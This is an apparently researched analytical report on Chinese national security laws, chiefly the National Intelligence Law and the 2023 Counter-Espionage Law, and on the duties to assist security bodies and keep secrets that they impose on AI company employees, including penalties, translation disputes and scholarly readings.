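# National security laws that oblige Chinese tech employees to assist the state and keep secrets

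## The security bodies, the laws and the two kinds of duty

China's national security laws require companies and individuals to help the security services and to keep certain information secret. These duties apply to citizens and organisations generally, including the staff of AI companies. Four laws matter most to people who work in technology. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 contains the best-known provision, a general instruction to support intelligence work. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 defines espionage and gives investigators their powers. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers, among other things, data that security bodies want to collect, and the State Secrets Law governs classified information and the people who handle it. In 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added Order No. 841, a regulation that lets the authorities stop some people who break technology rules from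 leaving the country.

These texts belong to a much larger body of law. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) quotes the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, as counting "more than 20" specialised national security laws under Xi Jinping and over 110 further laws and regulations with national security clauses.

### The duty to assist and the duty of secrecy

These laws impose two duties that accounts of them often confuse. The duty to assist requires a person to help a security body by giving access, answering questions, handing over data or providing technical help. The duty of secrecy prohibits a person from disclosing protected information. An engineer who refuses to pull a user's chat logs for an investigator may violate the duty to assist, while one who posts a classified test result online may violate the duty of secrecy.

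The duty to assist mostly begins with a request from an official, so the person can ask who wants the help and on what authority. The duty of secrecy applies without a request, from the time the person learns the secret. Someone asked for help can dispute whether the body has the power to demand it and whether the help is necessary, while someone accused of leaking usually disputes whether the information was protected. Both duties can arise in a single episode, since a person who helps an investigation may then have to keep quiet about it. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which Carlsson (2025) quotes in Swedish in *Kinas underrättelselag*, combines them in one sentence that requires people to support the intelligence services and protect any intelligence secrets they know of.

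The National Security Law of 2015 more plainly sets the duty to assist the state beside the duty to keep its secrets. It is a framework statute whose subjects range from food supply to outer space. In DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015), Article 11 gives citizens, state bodies, parties, enterprises and other organisations the "responsibility and duty to safeguard national security". Article 77 lists specific duties for citizens and organisations. They must report clues about harmful acts, even if no official has asked, and truthfully provide evidence they know of. They must also provide "convenient conditions or other kinds of assistance" to national security work, and "necessary support and assistance" to state security organs, police and relevant military bodies. The next item is keeping state secrets. Article 79 adds that enterprises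 must cooperate with security measures that government departments adopt.

The 2015 National Security Law imposed a general duty to assist the state two years before the National Intelligence Law, but none of its 84 articles sets a fine or a term of detention for breaching that duty. Article 13 provides for legal liability "according to the law", which in practice means that the penalties are in other statutes.

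The State Security Law of 1993 already required citizens and organisations to provide "convenience or other assistance" for state security work (Article 16, in the unofficial translation on Refworld). When state security organs were gathering evidence, those concerned had to provide information (Article 18). Article 19 added a duty to keep state secrets. The law's penalties were narrower than its duties. Article 26 allowed up to 15 days' detention for a person who knew of someone else's espionage crime and refused to tell investigators about it, and Article 27 allowed the same for deliberate obstruction. Failing to give the general assistance required by Article 16 carried no penalty of its own, although an official could presumably have treated a stubborn refusal as obstruction. The Counter-Espionage Law replaced this statute in 2014, according to *State Security Law of the People's Republic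 of China* (2015), a page by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC).

Carlsson concludes from this history that the 2017 law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as largely putting existing practice into writing, though with real changes to how the services coordinate.

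The dates of the main texts, several of them from Carlsson, Greitens and a law firm's briefing, CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), are these:

- 1988: China adopts the State Secrets Law.
- 22 February 1993: the State Security Law takes effect.
- 1 November 2014: the Counter-Espionage Law replaces it.
- 1 July 2015: the National Security Law takes effect.
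- 28 June 2017: the National Intelligence Law takes effect. Legislators amend it in 2018.
- December 2017: detailed implementing rules for the Counter-Espionage Law appear.
- 2021: the Data Security Law takes effect.
- 1 July 2023: the revised Counter-Espionage Law takes effect.
- 1 May 2024: the revised State Secrets Law takes effect.
- 15 September 2026: Order No. 841, which the State Council published on 22 July, takes effect.

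### Who can make a demand

Article 77 of the National Security Law names three recipients of assistance. The first, which the translation calls "national security bodies", are the state security organs, meaning the Ministry of State Security and its provincial and city bureaus. According to Greitens, the government created the ministry in 1983 by merging the police's counter-intelligence department with the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department. The ministry has had a domestic focus since its founding, though foreigners tend to know it for hacking. Outsiders do not know its size. Greitens cites a historian's figure of 800,000 staff, which came from an anonymous FBI official.

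Article 6 of the Counter-Espionage Law, in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), makes these organs the competent authority for espionage cases and requires the police, the secrecy departments and the military to cooperate with them. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

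The second body is the police, under the Ministry of Public Security. They handle ordinary crime but also carry out political surveillance, and an essay in China Leadership Monitor describes the Party as relying mainly on the two ministries to watch known or suspected targets. The police also regulate technology companies. ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026) describes Decree No. 176, a Ministry of Public Security rule in force since 1 October 2026. The rule extends police inspections from internet services to corporate data processing and cross-border data transfers, with checks on data classification and algorithm safety. A company's first contact with a security body may well be an inspection of this kind rather than an espionage investigation.

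Military intelligence has a separate chain of command. The National Intelligence Law does not name any agency, but Article 3 puts military intelligence under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to the Government of Canada's analysis, an early draft implied some sharing of this authority, but the final text removed the suggestion. Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* identifies five regional "technical reconnaissance bases" that collect intelligence for the military, each roughly matched to a military theatre. Civilian offices probably could not overrule a request from military intelligence.

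The National Intelligence Law does not mention the Party's united front organs, which cultivate overseas Chinese and other outsiders and gather intelligence in the process. These organs may ask for help, and people may find it unwise to refuse, but that law does not give the organs a right to it.

### Laws, regulations, rules and unpublished instructions

How far a document binds a citizen depends on who issued it. China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the English text of the statute on lawmaking, ranks the constitution first. Laws, which only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass, rank second. They include the four main laws and the National Security Law. Administrative regulations, such as Order No. 841, rank below laws. The State Council issues them, and the premier signs them. Ministry rules, such as Decree No. 176, rank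 below administrative regulations.

A document's legal rank limits the duties and penalties it can impose. Under Article 11 of the Legislation Law, only laws can create crimes, criminal punishments or penalties that restrict personal freedom, and Article 12 bars the legislature from delegating those subjects to the State Council. A ministry therefore cannot create an offence or a new ground for detention by decree. Under Article 91, it can add to citizens' obligations only if a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order provides a basis. This is why lower-ranking documents rely on higher ones for their powers. Decree No. 176 draws on enforcement powers in the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, trace the exit bans in Order No. 841 to Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law.

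Articles 78 and 97 require the government to publish regulations and ministry rules. They do not cover a State Council "decision or order", which Article 91 also accepts as a basis for new obligations.

An unpublished instruction has no place in the ranking. Under the text of the Legislation Law, an internal circular cannot create a duty for a private citizen, but it can change what officials do. Schwarck (2024), in *The Power Vertical*, reconstructs two reorganisations of the state security system that took place largely out of public view. In 2000 the leadership put city bureaus under provincial ones, in changes that the Party's Organisation Department called "highly secret in nature". In 2016–17 it put the provincial bureaus under the ministry, which Schwarck had to infer from sources such as a bureau chief's article and a provincial government's annual report. If the command structure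 of the main security service can change this way, an employee may well meet an officer acting on an instruction that the employee will never see. The employee could reasonably ask which published law the officer is relying on, though this takes courage.

### Administrative and criminal penalties

An agency can impose an administrative penalty without a trial. These penalties include warnings, fines and administrative detention, usually for up to 15 days. A criminal penalty requires prosecution and conviction in court, and can mean years in prison. State security organs handle both kinds of case. Article 42 of the National Security Law gives them and the police powers of investigation, detention, inquiry and arrest, so the organisation that asks an employee for help can often detain them too.

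The same conduct can fall on either track, depending on how serious the authorities think it is. Under Article 28 of the 1993 law, leaking a state secret that concerned state security brought up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the leak amounted to a crime. Article 31 gave the detained person 15 days to ask the next higher organ to reconsider and, after its answer, another 15 days to sue. The detention could easily have ended before a judge heard the case, and a successful challenge would then have cleared the person's record only after they had served it.

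State security organs can bar a person suspected of espionage from leaving the country for a set period, without a penalty decision or a conviction, under Article 24 of the Ministry of State Security's *Implementing Rules of the Anti-Espionage Law of the People’s Republic of China*. For a researcher with a job offer or a family abroad, an exit ban may be worse than two weeks in detention.

### Contesting a demand under Party leadership

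The National Security Law gives citizens remedies on paper. Article 82 gives citizens and organisations the right to complain about unlawful acts by officials in national security work, and Article 83 limits special restrictions on rights to what national security requires. How well these provisions protect people in practice depends on who hears the complaint.

Courts, prosecutors, police and state security all belong to what the Party calls the political-legal sector, so a judge hearing a complaint against a state security bureau works within the same Party-run system as the bureau. An essay in China Leadership Monitor on the Party commission that oversees this sector describes the commission as the Party's "taskmaster for domestic security" and puts the sector's size at close to 2.7 million people. A Party directive of January 2019 declared the Party's absolute leadership over all of these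 institutions, including the courts. Li (2019), in *Analysis Of the Chinese Communist Party’s Political-Legal Work Directive*, interprets this as a complete break with the idea of judicial independence. Chen Yixin's career shows how close the institutions are. According to Greitens, Chen became secretary-general of the commission in 2018, still held the post in July 2022, and took over the Ministry of State Security soon afterwards.

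Chinese courts may still be useful to an engineer. *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (Horsley, 2019) describes a dual system in which increasingly sophisticated laws and institutions generally protect most people, while the authorities deal outside the law with those they consider a danger to the party-state. A dispute over unpaid wages will normally be handled within the law, but a refusal to help state security might not be, and the person refusing has little say in the matter.

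The reorganisation of 2016–17 also ended local Party committees' control over the state security bureaus in their area, which had allowed the committees to block the bureaus' operations. According to Schwarck, some committees interfered, for instance with the bureaus' scrutiny of foreign investment projects, and some worried that more security work would scare away foreign and Taiwanese businesspeople. A company that mattered to its city could hope for informal protection from the local committee. Now a citizen or local agency that wants to challenge an operation has to take the dispute up to the ministry. Schwarck calls this process onerous and says it may invite unwanted attention from the central authorities.

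Carlsson attributes the difficulty of refusing to basic power relations and custom, which fits this evidence better than any single article of law does. This also makes the difficulty hard to measure from outside, because there is no court judgment when a person quietly gives in or an officer accepts a refusal.

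## Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

Most foreign debate about the 32-article National Intelligence Law concerns the first sentence of Article 7. In the Chinese text (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国国家情报法*, 2017), that sentence requires any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" (依法), and to protect any intelligence work secrets they learn. The second sentence promises state protection to those who help.

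Translations of the law differ in important ways. Carlsson's Swedish version of Article 7 omits "in accordance with law" and refers to cooperation with the intelligence service, while the Chinese text refers to intelligence work. An English copy on a Brown University server, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), is a machine translation. Its Article 7 contains a nonsensical requirement to keep secrets "known to the public", and its Article 28 says an obstructive employee is to be "dismissed", although the Chinese term (处分) covers any disciplinary sanction.

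The 2018 amendment was minor. Its visible effect was to add veterans' affairs and medical insurance departments to the bodies that Article 24 requires to help resettle people who have contributed to intelligence work. The 2018 text was still current in March 2026, when Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, updated its translation, *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026).

### How a request works

Article 7 does not itself assign anyone a task, so an engineer who has never met an intelligence officer has no obvious way to fulfil or breach the duty to assist. Tasks can come through Article 14, which allows intelligence bodies lawfully doing intelligence work to ask the relevant state organs, organisations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. Article 5 limits these bodies to the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police and military intelligence. An official from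 a city's science bureau or a manager therefore cannot make an Article 14 request on their own authority, though either might pass one on.

The Chinese verb translated here as "ask", 要求, can mean anything from requesting to demanding, and translations differ. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) translates it as "may demand", Du and Yu (2020) as "may require", and the Government of Canada's paper as "request". The law uses softer verbs elsewhere. Under Article 18 the agencies apply to customs (提请) for exemption from inspection, and under Article 28 they recommend (建议) that an employer discipline someone. An engineer would therefore probably understand 要求 as closer to "require" than to "ask".

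Article 14 limits the power to lawful work, "relevant" people and "necessary" help. No article makes anyone outside the agencies responsible for deciding whether help is necessary, so the officer makes the initial decision.

Articles 16 and 17 give the agencies powers that depend less on people's willingness to cooperate. Under Article 16, officers on a lawful task may enter restricted places, question organisations and individuals, and read or take files, materials and objects. At an AI company, that could presumably include chat logs or an employee's laptop. Tanner points out that Article 16 lets officers question "individuals", which includes foreigners, whereas Articles 7 and 14 refer to citizens. Article 17 lets officers use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and set up their own workplaces and equipment there if necessary. They must return what they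 took, pay for its use and compensate for any loss. Article 17 does not list software or labour, so an agency that wants an engineer to write code for it would have to rely on Article 12 or 14.

Article 16 also requires officers to obtain approval and to show identification, two separate conditions that the machine translation merges. Officers do not have to show the approval. Amnesty International's *China Submission to the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission* (2017) objected that the draft did not describe the approval process or require an independent court to give permission case by case, and the final text also omits both. The requisition clause in Article 17 does not mention approval. It refers only to "relevant state regulations", a phrase used throughout this chapter without specifying which regulations. Tanner expected officials to write more detailed rules and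 warned that they might circulate them only internally.

Tanner also reports that, shortly before the law passed, a corporate cybersecurity specialist feared that state security officers could simply arrive at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical cooperation. The law's text permits something close to this.

Article 12, by contrast, allows the agencies to establish "cooperative relationships" with individuals and organisations and to entrust them with work. This wording describes recruitment, and other articles provide the benefits: commendations and rewards for major contributions (Article 9), protection or rescue when a helper or close relative is in danger (Article 23), a job or other placement (Article 24), and compensation for injury, death or lost property (Article 25). The Government of Canada's paper suggests that agents may have wanted such reassurance,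 because there was no publicly known case in which a Chinese service had helped an agent escape prosecution.

An engineer who refuses a cooperative relationship under Article 12 is in a better legal position than one who refuses a request under Article 14, because a cooperative relationship implies that both sides agreed to it. This offers little protection, though, because the same officer can then make an Article 14 request.

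### Declining and obstructing

Article 28 sets out the relevant penalty for refusals. It applies to anyone who, in violation of the law, "obstructs" (阻碍) intelligence bodies or their staff in lawful intelligence work. The agency may recommend that the person's employer impose discipline, or the state security organs or police may give a warning or up to 15 days' detention. If the conduct amounts to a crime, prosecution follows. Military intelligence can recommend discipline but cannot detain anyone under this article. The article does not provide for fining a company or suspending its licence, so the pressure falls mostly on individual staff.

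No article sets a penalty for merely declining to help. Article 28 suggests that this omission matters legally, because it requires both a violation of the law and an act of obstruction. If every failure to assist counted as obstruction, the second condition would add nothing. Chinese legislators had penalised one kind of refusal before, since the 1993 State Security Law had a separate penalty for withholding knowledge of an espionage crime.

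Foreign commentators often overlook this distinction. In *Draft Intelligence Law Portends Further Squeeze on China’s Civil Society* (2017), the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders wrote that the draft required every citizen to collaborate secretly, and that one could "otherwise" face 15 days' detention or prosecution. In both the draft and the final law, the penalty was for obstruction. Doshi (2024) told the US Senate that China's newer security laws can compel people and companies to cooperate with the intelligence services and keep that cooperation secret. "Compel" fairly describes entry and requisition, but it is accurate for a request under Article 14 only if the authorities treat a refusal as obstruction.

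Tanner's main criticism of the penalty clause is that it neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from a mere failure to support, assist or cooperate. An engineer who deletes logs that an officer has come to collect, or warns the person under investigation, is clearly obstructing. An engineer who declines to spend a year building a monitoring tool is clearly not, because the agency can still ask somebody else. A harder case is an engineer who holds the only password to a system that the officer has approval to inspect. Staying silent would block a power that Article 16 grants, so an officer could plausibly call it obstruction.

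According to Tanner, nothing in the 2017 National Intelligence Law expressly permits a person to refuse to answer questions or grant access. China's Criminal Procedure Law requires people to answer investigators truthfully and gives them no right to silence. Tanner was unsure whether the same rule applies to questioning under the intelligence law.

The state security organs and the police, either of which may have made the request, initially decide what counts as merely declining it.

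Criminal liability depends on the Criminal Law. In the 1997 text reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Intelligence-Related Legal Documents*, Article 277 sets a maximum of three years in prison for using violence or threats to obstruct state personnel in their duties. The article also applies this punishment to anyone who, without violence or threats, deliberately obstructs state security organs or police in a national security task, if serious consequences follow. An employee who quietly declines to help cannot know in advance what consequences an investigator will later attribute to the refusal.

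Article 29 sets the same scale of penalties for leaks, but it covers only "state secrets" related to intelligence work, a narrower category than the "national intelligence work secrets" that Article 7 requires people to keep. An employee who tells a colleague that an officer came to the office and asked about a user has probably broken the duty in Article 7. Article 29 applies only if the visit or the question was a state secret, which depends on how it was classified under the State Secrets Law.

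A person who thinks a demand is unlawful can use Article 27, which lets anyone report or accuse an intelligence body that exceeds its powers. The authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and the article forbids retaliation. Article 31 provides for discipline or prosecution of officers who abuse their powers. However, the law contains no procedure for suspending a demand during the investigation or for bringing a lawsuit. Tanner thinks companies may only be able to complain to the agencies themselves.

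### The record of punishments

A Chinese-language web search for people punished under Article 28 turns up statutes and cases about espionage or leaked secrets, but nobody punished under that article. The results include collections of "typical cases" that the state security organs release around National Security Education Day on 15 April, such as *国家安全机关公布一批危害国家安全典型案例* (Guangde Municipal Government, 2023), a town government's repost.

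One case from the 2024 collection, translated by the Japanese export-control body CISTEC in *国家安全部が我が国の国家安全を脅かす典型的事件を公表* (2025), concerns a former deputy general manager at a rare-earth company. An employee of a foreign metals firm's Shanghai branch offered the manager money for details of China's rare-earth purchases and stockpiles. The manager held a post that handled secrets and knew that rules prohibited sharing the information. In the typical case, a foreigner or foreign firm wants something and an insider is tempted. This case concerns disclosure, not an employee's refusal of a Chinese officer's request.

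The lack of a known case is weak evidence that refusing is safe. A web search does not cover court records or databases of administrative penalties, and a warning or a few days' detention may never become public. The ministry publishes cases to warn people about foreign spies, and a story about a citizen who refused its officers would not serve that purpose. Officers may also rarely need Article 28, if few people refuse or if informal pressure is enough.

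### The draft of May 2017

The State Council submitted the bill to the legislature, where Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, presented it. NPC Observer's *25th Session Watch Pt. 2* noted that state media had reported nothing about the bill's content in the four days since, which was unusual even for a security law. The legislature published a draft on 16 May 2017, took comments until 4 June and passed the law on 27 June. Quartz's *What you need to know about China’s intelligence law that takes effect* described the process as relatively fast, with only two rounds of discussion.

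Amnesty, the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders and the law firm Jones Day, in *A New Chinese National Intelligence Law Is on Its Way* (2017), each described the draft article by article. Set beside the final text, their accounts show these differences:

| Subject | Draft of 16 May 2017 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assist | State organs, armed forces, political parties, social groups, enterprises, public institutions and citizens (Article 6) | "Any organisation or citizen" (Article 7) |
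| Further duty to take part | Intelligence collection and collaboration as an obligation of government departments, enterprises, institutions and citizens (Article 13) | No such article; the agencies may ask for "necessary" help (Article 14) |
| Foreigners who harm national security in China | Legal liability (Article 11) | No liability clause; a duty on the agencies to gather intelligence about such acts (Article 11) |
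| Where to report abuses | Higher-level organs or related departments (Article 24) | A right to report, without naming the organ that receives the report (Article 27) |
| Obstruction | Up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution (Article 25) | The same maximum (Article 28) |

Tanner and Carlsson interpret the first row in opposite ways. Tanner infers from the removal of "enterprises" and "social groups" that the drafters had to soften the bill. Carlsson thinks they deliberately chose the general word "organisation" to include every type. Carlsson has the better argument about who is covered, because a company is an organisation in the ordinary sense and "any organisation" makes no exceptions. Tanner also doubted that the change would help foreign businesses much, because officers could approach the businesses' staff as citizens or individuals.

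The second row supports Tanner more, although it has attracted less attention. If the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders summarised draft Article 13 correctly, the draft obliged companies and citizens to collect intelligence. The final law contains no comparable sentence. An employee's practical duty now begins when an agency requests help, which must be "necessary". The duty is therefore narrower on paper, which counts against the claim that the law orders Chinese people to spy.

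### Defensive and offensive readings

That claim still circulates. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes Article 7 as an announcement that the Party would compel citizens and companies "to steal secrets from the rest of the world". Article 7 does not mention stealing or foreign targets. The serious disagreement is about whether the help the law requires goes beyond protecting China from spies.

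Tanner argues that the 2017 National Intelligence Law shifted legal obligations from "defense" to "offense". The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 obliged organisations to prevent and stop espionage, so an engineer might have to report a suspicious approach from a foreign consultant. Under the 2017 law, the same engineer might have to help an agency obtain information it wants. Tanner adds that the law never defines "intelligence", and contrasts it with Executive Order 12333, the main American rules on intelligence collection, which set out definitions and prohibitions.

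Articles 2 and 10 support this. Article 10 lets the agencies use the necessary methods to work inside and outside China, though the Chinese text, unlike the machine translation, requires them to do so in accordance with law. Article 2 gives intelligence work purposes well beyond catching spies, including informing major state decisions and protecting "sustainable" economic and social development. Tanner is less convincing about how new the duty was, since the laws of 1993 and 2015 had already required citizens to help security bodies in general terms. The 2017 law added an explicit link between that duty and intelligence work.

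Jeremy Daum is more sceptical. He founded China Law Translate, a website of open-source translations and analysis, and is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, according to The Wire China. Writing on the website in 2024, he doubted that the legislature meant to make ordinary people active participants in intelligence work. He cites the words "in accordance with law", the lack of a penalty for declining, and the content of Article 11, but accepts that a direct request would be hard to resist. The Chinese legal scholar Gu Bin goes further and reads the law as defensive.

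Article 11 is the best evidence for both of them. It instructs the agencies to gather intelligence to help prevent, stop and punish acts that endanger China's national security and interests, where foreign organisations or individuals commit, direct or fund the acts, or collude in them with people in China. This is counter-intelligence, but Article 11 does not confine the agencies to that task, and it sits directly after Article 10 and in the same law as Article 2. Gu Bin's reading therefore fits Article 11 better than the law as a whole. The limits of Article 11 are also uncertain. According to the Government of Canada's paper, one could read it as covering only terrorists, spies and dissidents, but rules issued later in 2017 for the Counter-Espionage Law point to a wider group, including people who publish "distorted" facts that endanger state security.

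The phrase "in accordance with law" could mean that people must help only where a law specifically requires it, or that they must help in a lawful way. Daum's argument depends on the first meaning. But Article 14 itself authorises requests, so even under that meaning, a proper request to an engineer for necessary help may satisfy the condition. The phrase is most useful against improper requests, such as those from a body that Article 5 does not cover or those for help with something that Chinese law prohibits.

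Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect people's lawful rights and interests, gives an employee a similar argument. But it is addressed to the agencies, and the law provides only one way to enforce it, the complaint procedure in Article 27. Neither article lets an employee refuse to assist because of a general concern about rights.

Daum's point about the missing penalty is the strongest of the three because it is based on what Article 28 punishes. But it is weakened somewhat because no one outside the security bodies has a reliable say in what counts as obstruction.

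Whether the law is read as defensive or offensive may matter less to an employee of an AI company than the debate suggests. A request to identify users who have been in contact with foreign researchers would be defensive under Article 11. An employee could find it just as objectionable as a request to help collect information abroad, and the words "defensive in character" would provide no further ground for refusing it.

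## The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law

The Counter-Espionage Law is narrower than the National Intelligence Law because its duties concern spying against China, but it is harder for an employee to refuse because several of those duties carry their own fines or detention. The legislature rewrote the law in April 2023. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a law firm's guide for foreign companies, counts 29 new articles out of 71 and treats the wider definition of espionage in Article 4 as the most important change.

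### The wider definition of espionage

Article 4 lists six kinds of espionage. Several require a link to an "espionage organisation" such as the CIA or MI6, and according to Zhong Lun, the Ministry of State Security decides which organisations count. Article 4(3) requires no such link, so the foreign party can be a company, a university or a private individual. This was already true in 2014, when the item covered stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets or intelligence. The 2023 revision added "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", in the official English text on China Daily.

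Mondaq's *Data Protection And Cybersecurity Alert* (2023), which sets the old and new texts side by side, shows that the revision also expanded the definition of espionage to include cyberattacks on state organs and key infrastructure, and seeking refuge with a spy agency. Jeremy Daum, the sceptic about Article 7 of the intelligence law, says in Vumetric's *US authorities warn on China's new counter-espionage law* (2023) that many of the amendments restate powers the authorities had already issued since 2014. He still expects the definition's vagueness to have a "chilling effect" on Chinese citizens who have contact with foreigners, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023).

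A hypothetical case shows how much more the 2023 text covers. An engineer at an AI company builds a model that detects faults in a provincial power grid, then writes an unclassified report on the faults it misses. A consulting firm in Singapore offers the engineer 3,000 yuan for an hour's conversation and a copy of the report. Item 3 would have applied under the 2014 text only if the report was a state secret or intelligence, but it can apply under the 2023 text because a list of undetected grid faults plainly relates to national security.

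Under Article 4(3), the act is espionage only if a foreign party carries it out, instigates it, funds it or colludes with the person in China. Here the consulting firm's payment is enough. If the engineer gave the report to a friend at another Chinese company, with no foreign party behind the request, Article 4(3) would not apply, though other secrecy or data rules might. An employee in a foreign company's Beijing office could meet the foreign-party requirement by sending the report to head office.

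Article 4(3) also requires that providing the document be illegal, but it does not name the rules that make it so. Zhong Lun points to data export rules, under which a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and to rules that let only licensed firms carry out surveys for foreign clients. Sharing a paper that the company has lawfully cleared for publication should not be illegal in this sense. It is less clear whether a disclosure would be illegal if it broke an ordinary confidentiality clause in an employment contract.

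The link to national security is the loosest element, because the Counter-Espionage Law does not define "national security or interests". A report on a restaurant recommendation system would presumably fall outside it. A lot of AI work is harder to place, such as performance logs from scarce chips, or test results for a model that the police also use. Backer, in a blog commentary on the revised law, thinks the definition can cover "virtually any activity" if the context allows. That fairly describes the national security element, but not the whole item, which also requires a foreign party and an illegal act.

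The wider definition does not automatically make more conduct criminal. Article 111 of the Criminal Law, as Zhong Lun quotes it, still covers only state secrets and intelligence. An engineer who illegally gave a foreigner some other document would therefore seem to face an administrative penalty rather than a prison sentence.

This offers limited protection because "intelligence" is a broad category. Zhong Lun defines it as matters relating to national security and interests that are not public or should not become public under the relevant rules. Under Article 38, once a case is under way, the national or provincial secrecy department decides whether something qualifies. In one case, the former general manager of an agricultural technology company, surnamed Zhu, sold five types of parent rice seed abroad under the guise of cooperative seed production. The secrecy authorities assessed the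 seeds as intelligence. In January 2024, a court in Hefei sentenced Zhu to a year and a half in prison, and state security organs imposed administrative penalties on 17 other people.

### Duties that reach an employee

Article 8 sets the same two general duties for counter-espionage work as Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law sets for intelligence work. The Counter-Espionage Law also has the same gaps, since no article penalises a simple failure to support the work and Article 60 penalises only leaks of state secrets.

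Article 16 requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it promptly to a state security organ. Zhong Lun lists a hotline, a website and a WeChat account among the channels. The law does not penalise silence on its own, but it provides rewards for reports. According to University of Technology Sydney's *China's new anti-espionage law is sending a chill through foreign corporations*, a national campaign in August 2023 offered up to 500,000 yuan. Zhong Lun notes that investigations often begin with a report from a company's own employee or business partner, so an engineer who takes foreign consulting work has to consider colleagues as well as state security officers.

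Article 26 contains the duty most likely to affect an engineer's daily work. Officers on a counter-espionage task may read and take relevant documents, data, materials and items, and the people concerned must cooperate. The head of a state security organ at city level or above must approve, and officers may not take more than the task requires. Article 25 lets them inspect electronic devices and software with the same level of approval. Article 31 requires at least two officers, who must show their identification and the relevant legal documents. Employees can therefore check more than they can under Article 16 of the intelligence law, which does not require officers to show their approval. Zhong Lun advises companies to ask for the written notice and to have the scope of the inspection recorded.

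Under Article 32, when state security organs investigate espionage or collect evidence of it, the people concerned must provide information truthfully and "may not refuse". The Ministry of State Security's procedural rules allow one exception, a right to refuse irrelevant questions. Zhong Lun writes that any employee whom officers summon has this right, but the rule it quotes mentions only suspected offenders, so an engineer who is only a witness might be wise not to rely on it.

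Even here, the penalty is narrower than the duty. Article 60 punishes people who refuse to give evidence when they know that someone else has committed an espionage crime. This offence does not cover an engineer who declines to discuss a colleague without knowing whether the colleague is a spy. Officers could instead allege intentional obstruction, which Article 60 also punishes but the law does not define. None of these provisions mentions building tools for the state, so an officer who wanted an engineer to write software would have to rely on the general duty in Article 8.

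### Duties of the employer

Article 41 requires internet service providers, telecoms operators and delivery companies to give "necessary support and assistance" when a state security organ lawfully investigates espionage. A company that runs a public chatbot would probably count as an internet service provider. The article does not specify technical measures, but they would probably include tracing an account or retrieving its messages. The duty falls on the company, which will assign the work to an employee. In an emergency, Article 36 also allows state security organs to order a company to fix a vulnerability, stop a transmission or suspend a service.

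Article 12 makes every enterprise responsible for its own precautions against espionage, including educating its staff and mobilising them to prevent it. Articles 17 to 20 impose further duties on "key entities", organisations that the state considers vulnerable to spying. They must set up an internal security system with named responsibilities, train and manage their staff, and install physical and technical protection. They must also check on people who have left a classified post and are still in the cooling-off period. The law does not specify how the authorities select key entities, and it does not require the authorities to publish a list. An AI laboratory with defence contracts seems more likely to be selected than a company that makes shopping software.

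The first person to ask an employee about a foreign friend or a conference trip may therefore be a manager who is legally required to ask.

### Penalties

Outside the criminal courts, the main penalties are these, from the official text on China Daily:

| Article | Conduct | Penalty for a person | Penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Espionage short of a crime, or knowingly helping a spy | Warning or up to 15 days' detention; fine of up to 50,000 yuan, alone or in addition | Warning; fine of up to 500,000 yuan; possible suspension of business or loss of licences |
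| 56 | Neglecting precautions against espionage | Discipline for those responsible, in serious cases | Order to correct, official talk, warning or notice of criticism |
| 58 | Failing to give the support that Article 41 requires | None specified | Order to correct, warning or notice of criticism; penalties under other laws if it still refuses |
| 59 | Refusing to hand over data | As the Data Security Law provides | As the Data Security Law provides |
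| 60 | Leaking state secrets about counter-espionage work, withholding evidence of a known espionage crime, intentional obstruction and some related acts | Warning or up to 10 days' detention; possible fine of up to 30,000 yuan | None specified |
| 61 | Illegally obtaining or holding classified material | Warning or up to 10 days' detention | None specified |

The new Article 54 lets the state security organ impose an administrative penalty for espionage when a case is too weak or too minor to prosecute. The 2014 law provided only for criminal liability for espionage itself, so such cases had no obvious outcome. Once illegal gains reach 50,000 yuan, the maximum fine is five times the gains, so an engineer who earned 200,000 yuan from illegal consulting could be fined up to 1 million yuan.

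The revision also reduced some penalties. Mondaq's comparison shows that the maximum detention for obstruction and for withholding evidence fell from 15 days to 10, although the revision added a possible fine. Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law still allows 15 days for obstruction. An employee who obstructs the same officers could therefore be detained longer if the officers were doing intelligence work than if they were investigating espionage.

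Article 110 of the Criminal Law punishes joining a spy organisation or accepting a task from one with ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in minor cases. Courts have imposed death sentences for selling secrets. Article 55 of the Counter-Espionage Law allows lighter punishment, or none, for people who turn themselves in.

### Appealing against a penalty

Before imposing an administrative penalty, the state security organ must tell the person the facts, reasons and legal basis for it and hear their defence (Article 67). For certain penalties, the person can request a hearing, within five days of the notice according to Zhong Lun. After the decision, Article 68 gives the person 60 days to apply for administrative reconsideration (an internal review). Anyone dissatisfied with the result has 15 days to sue.

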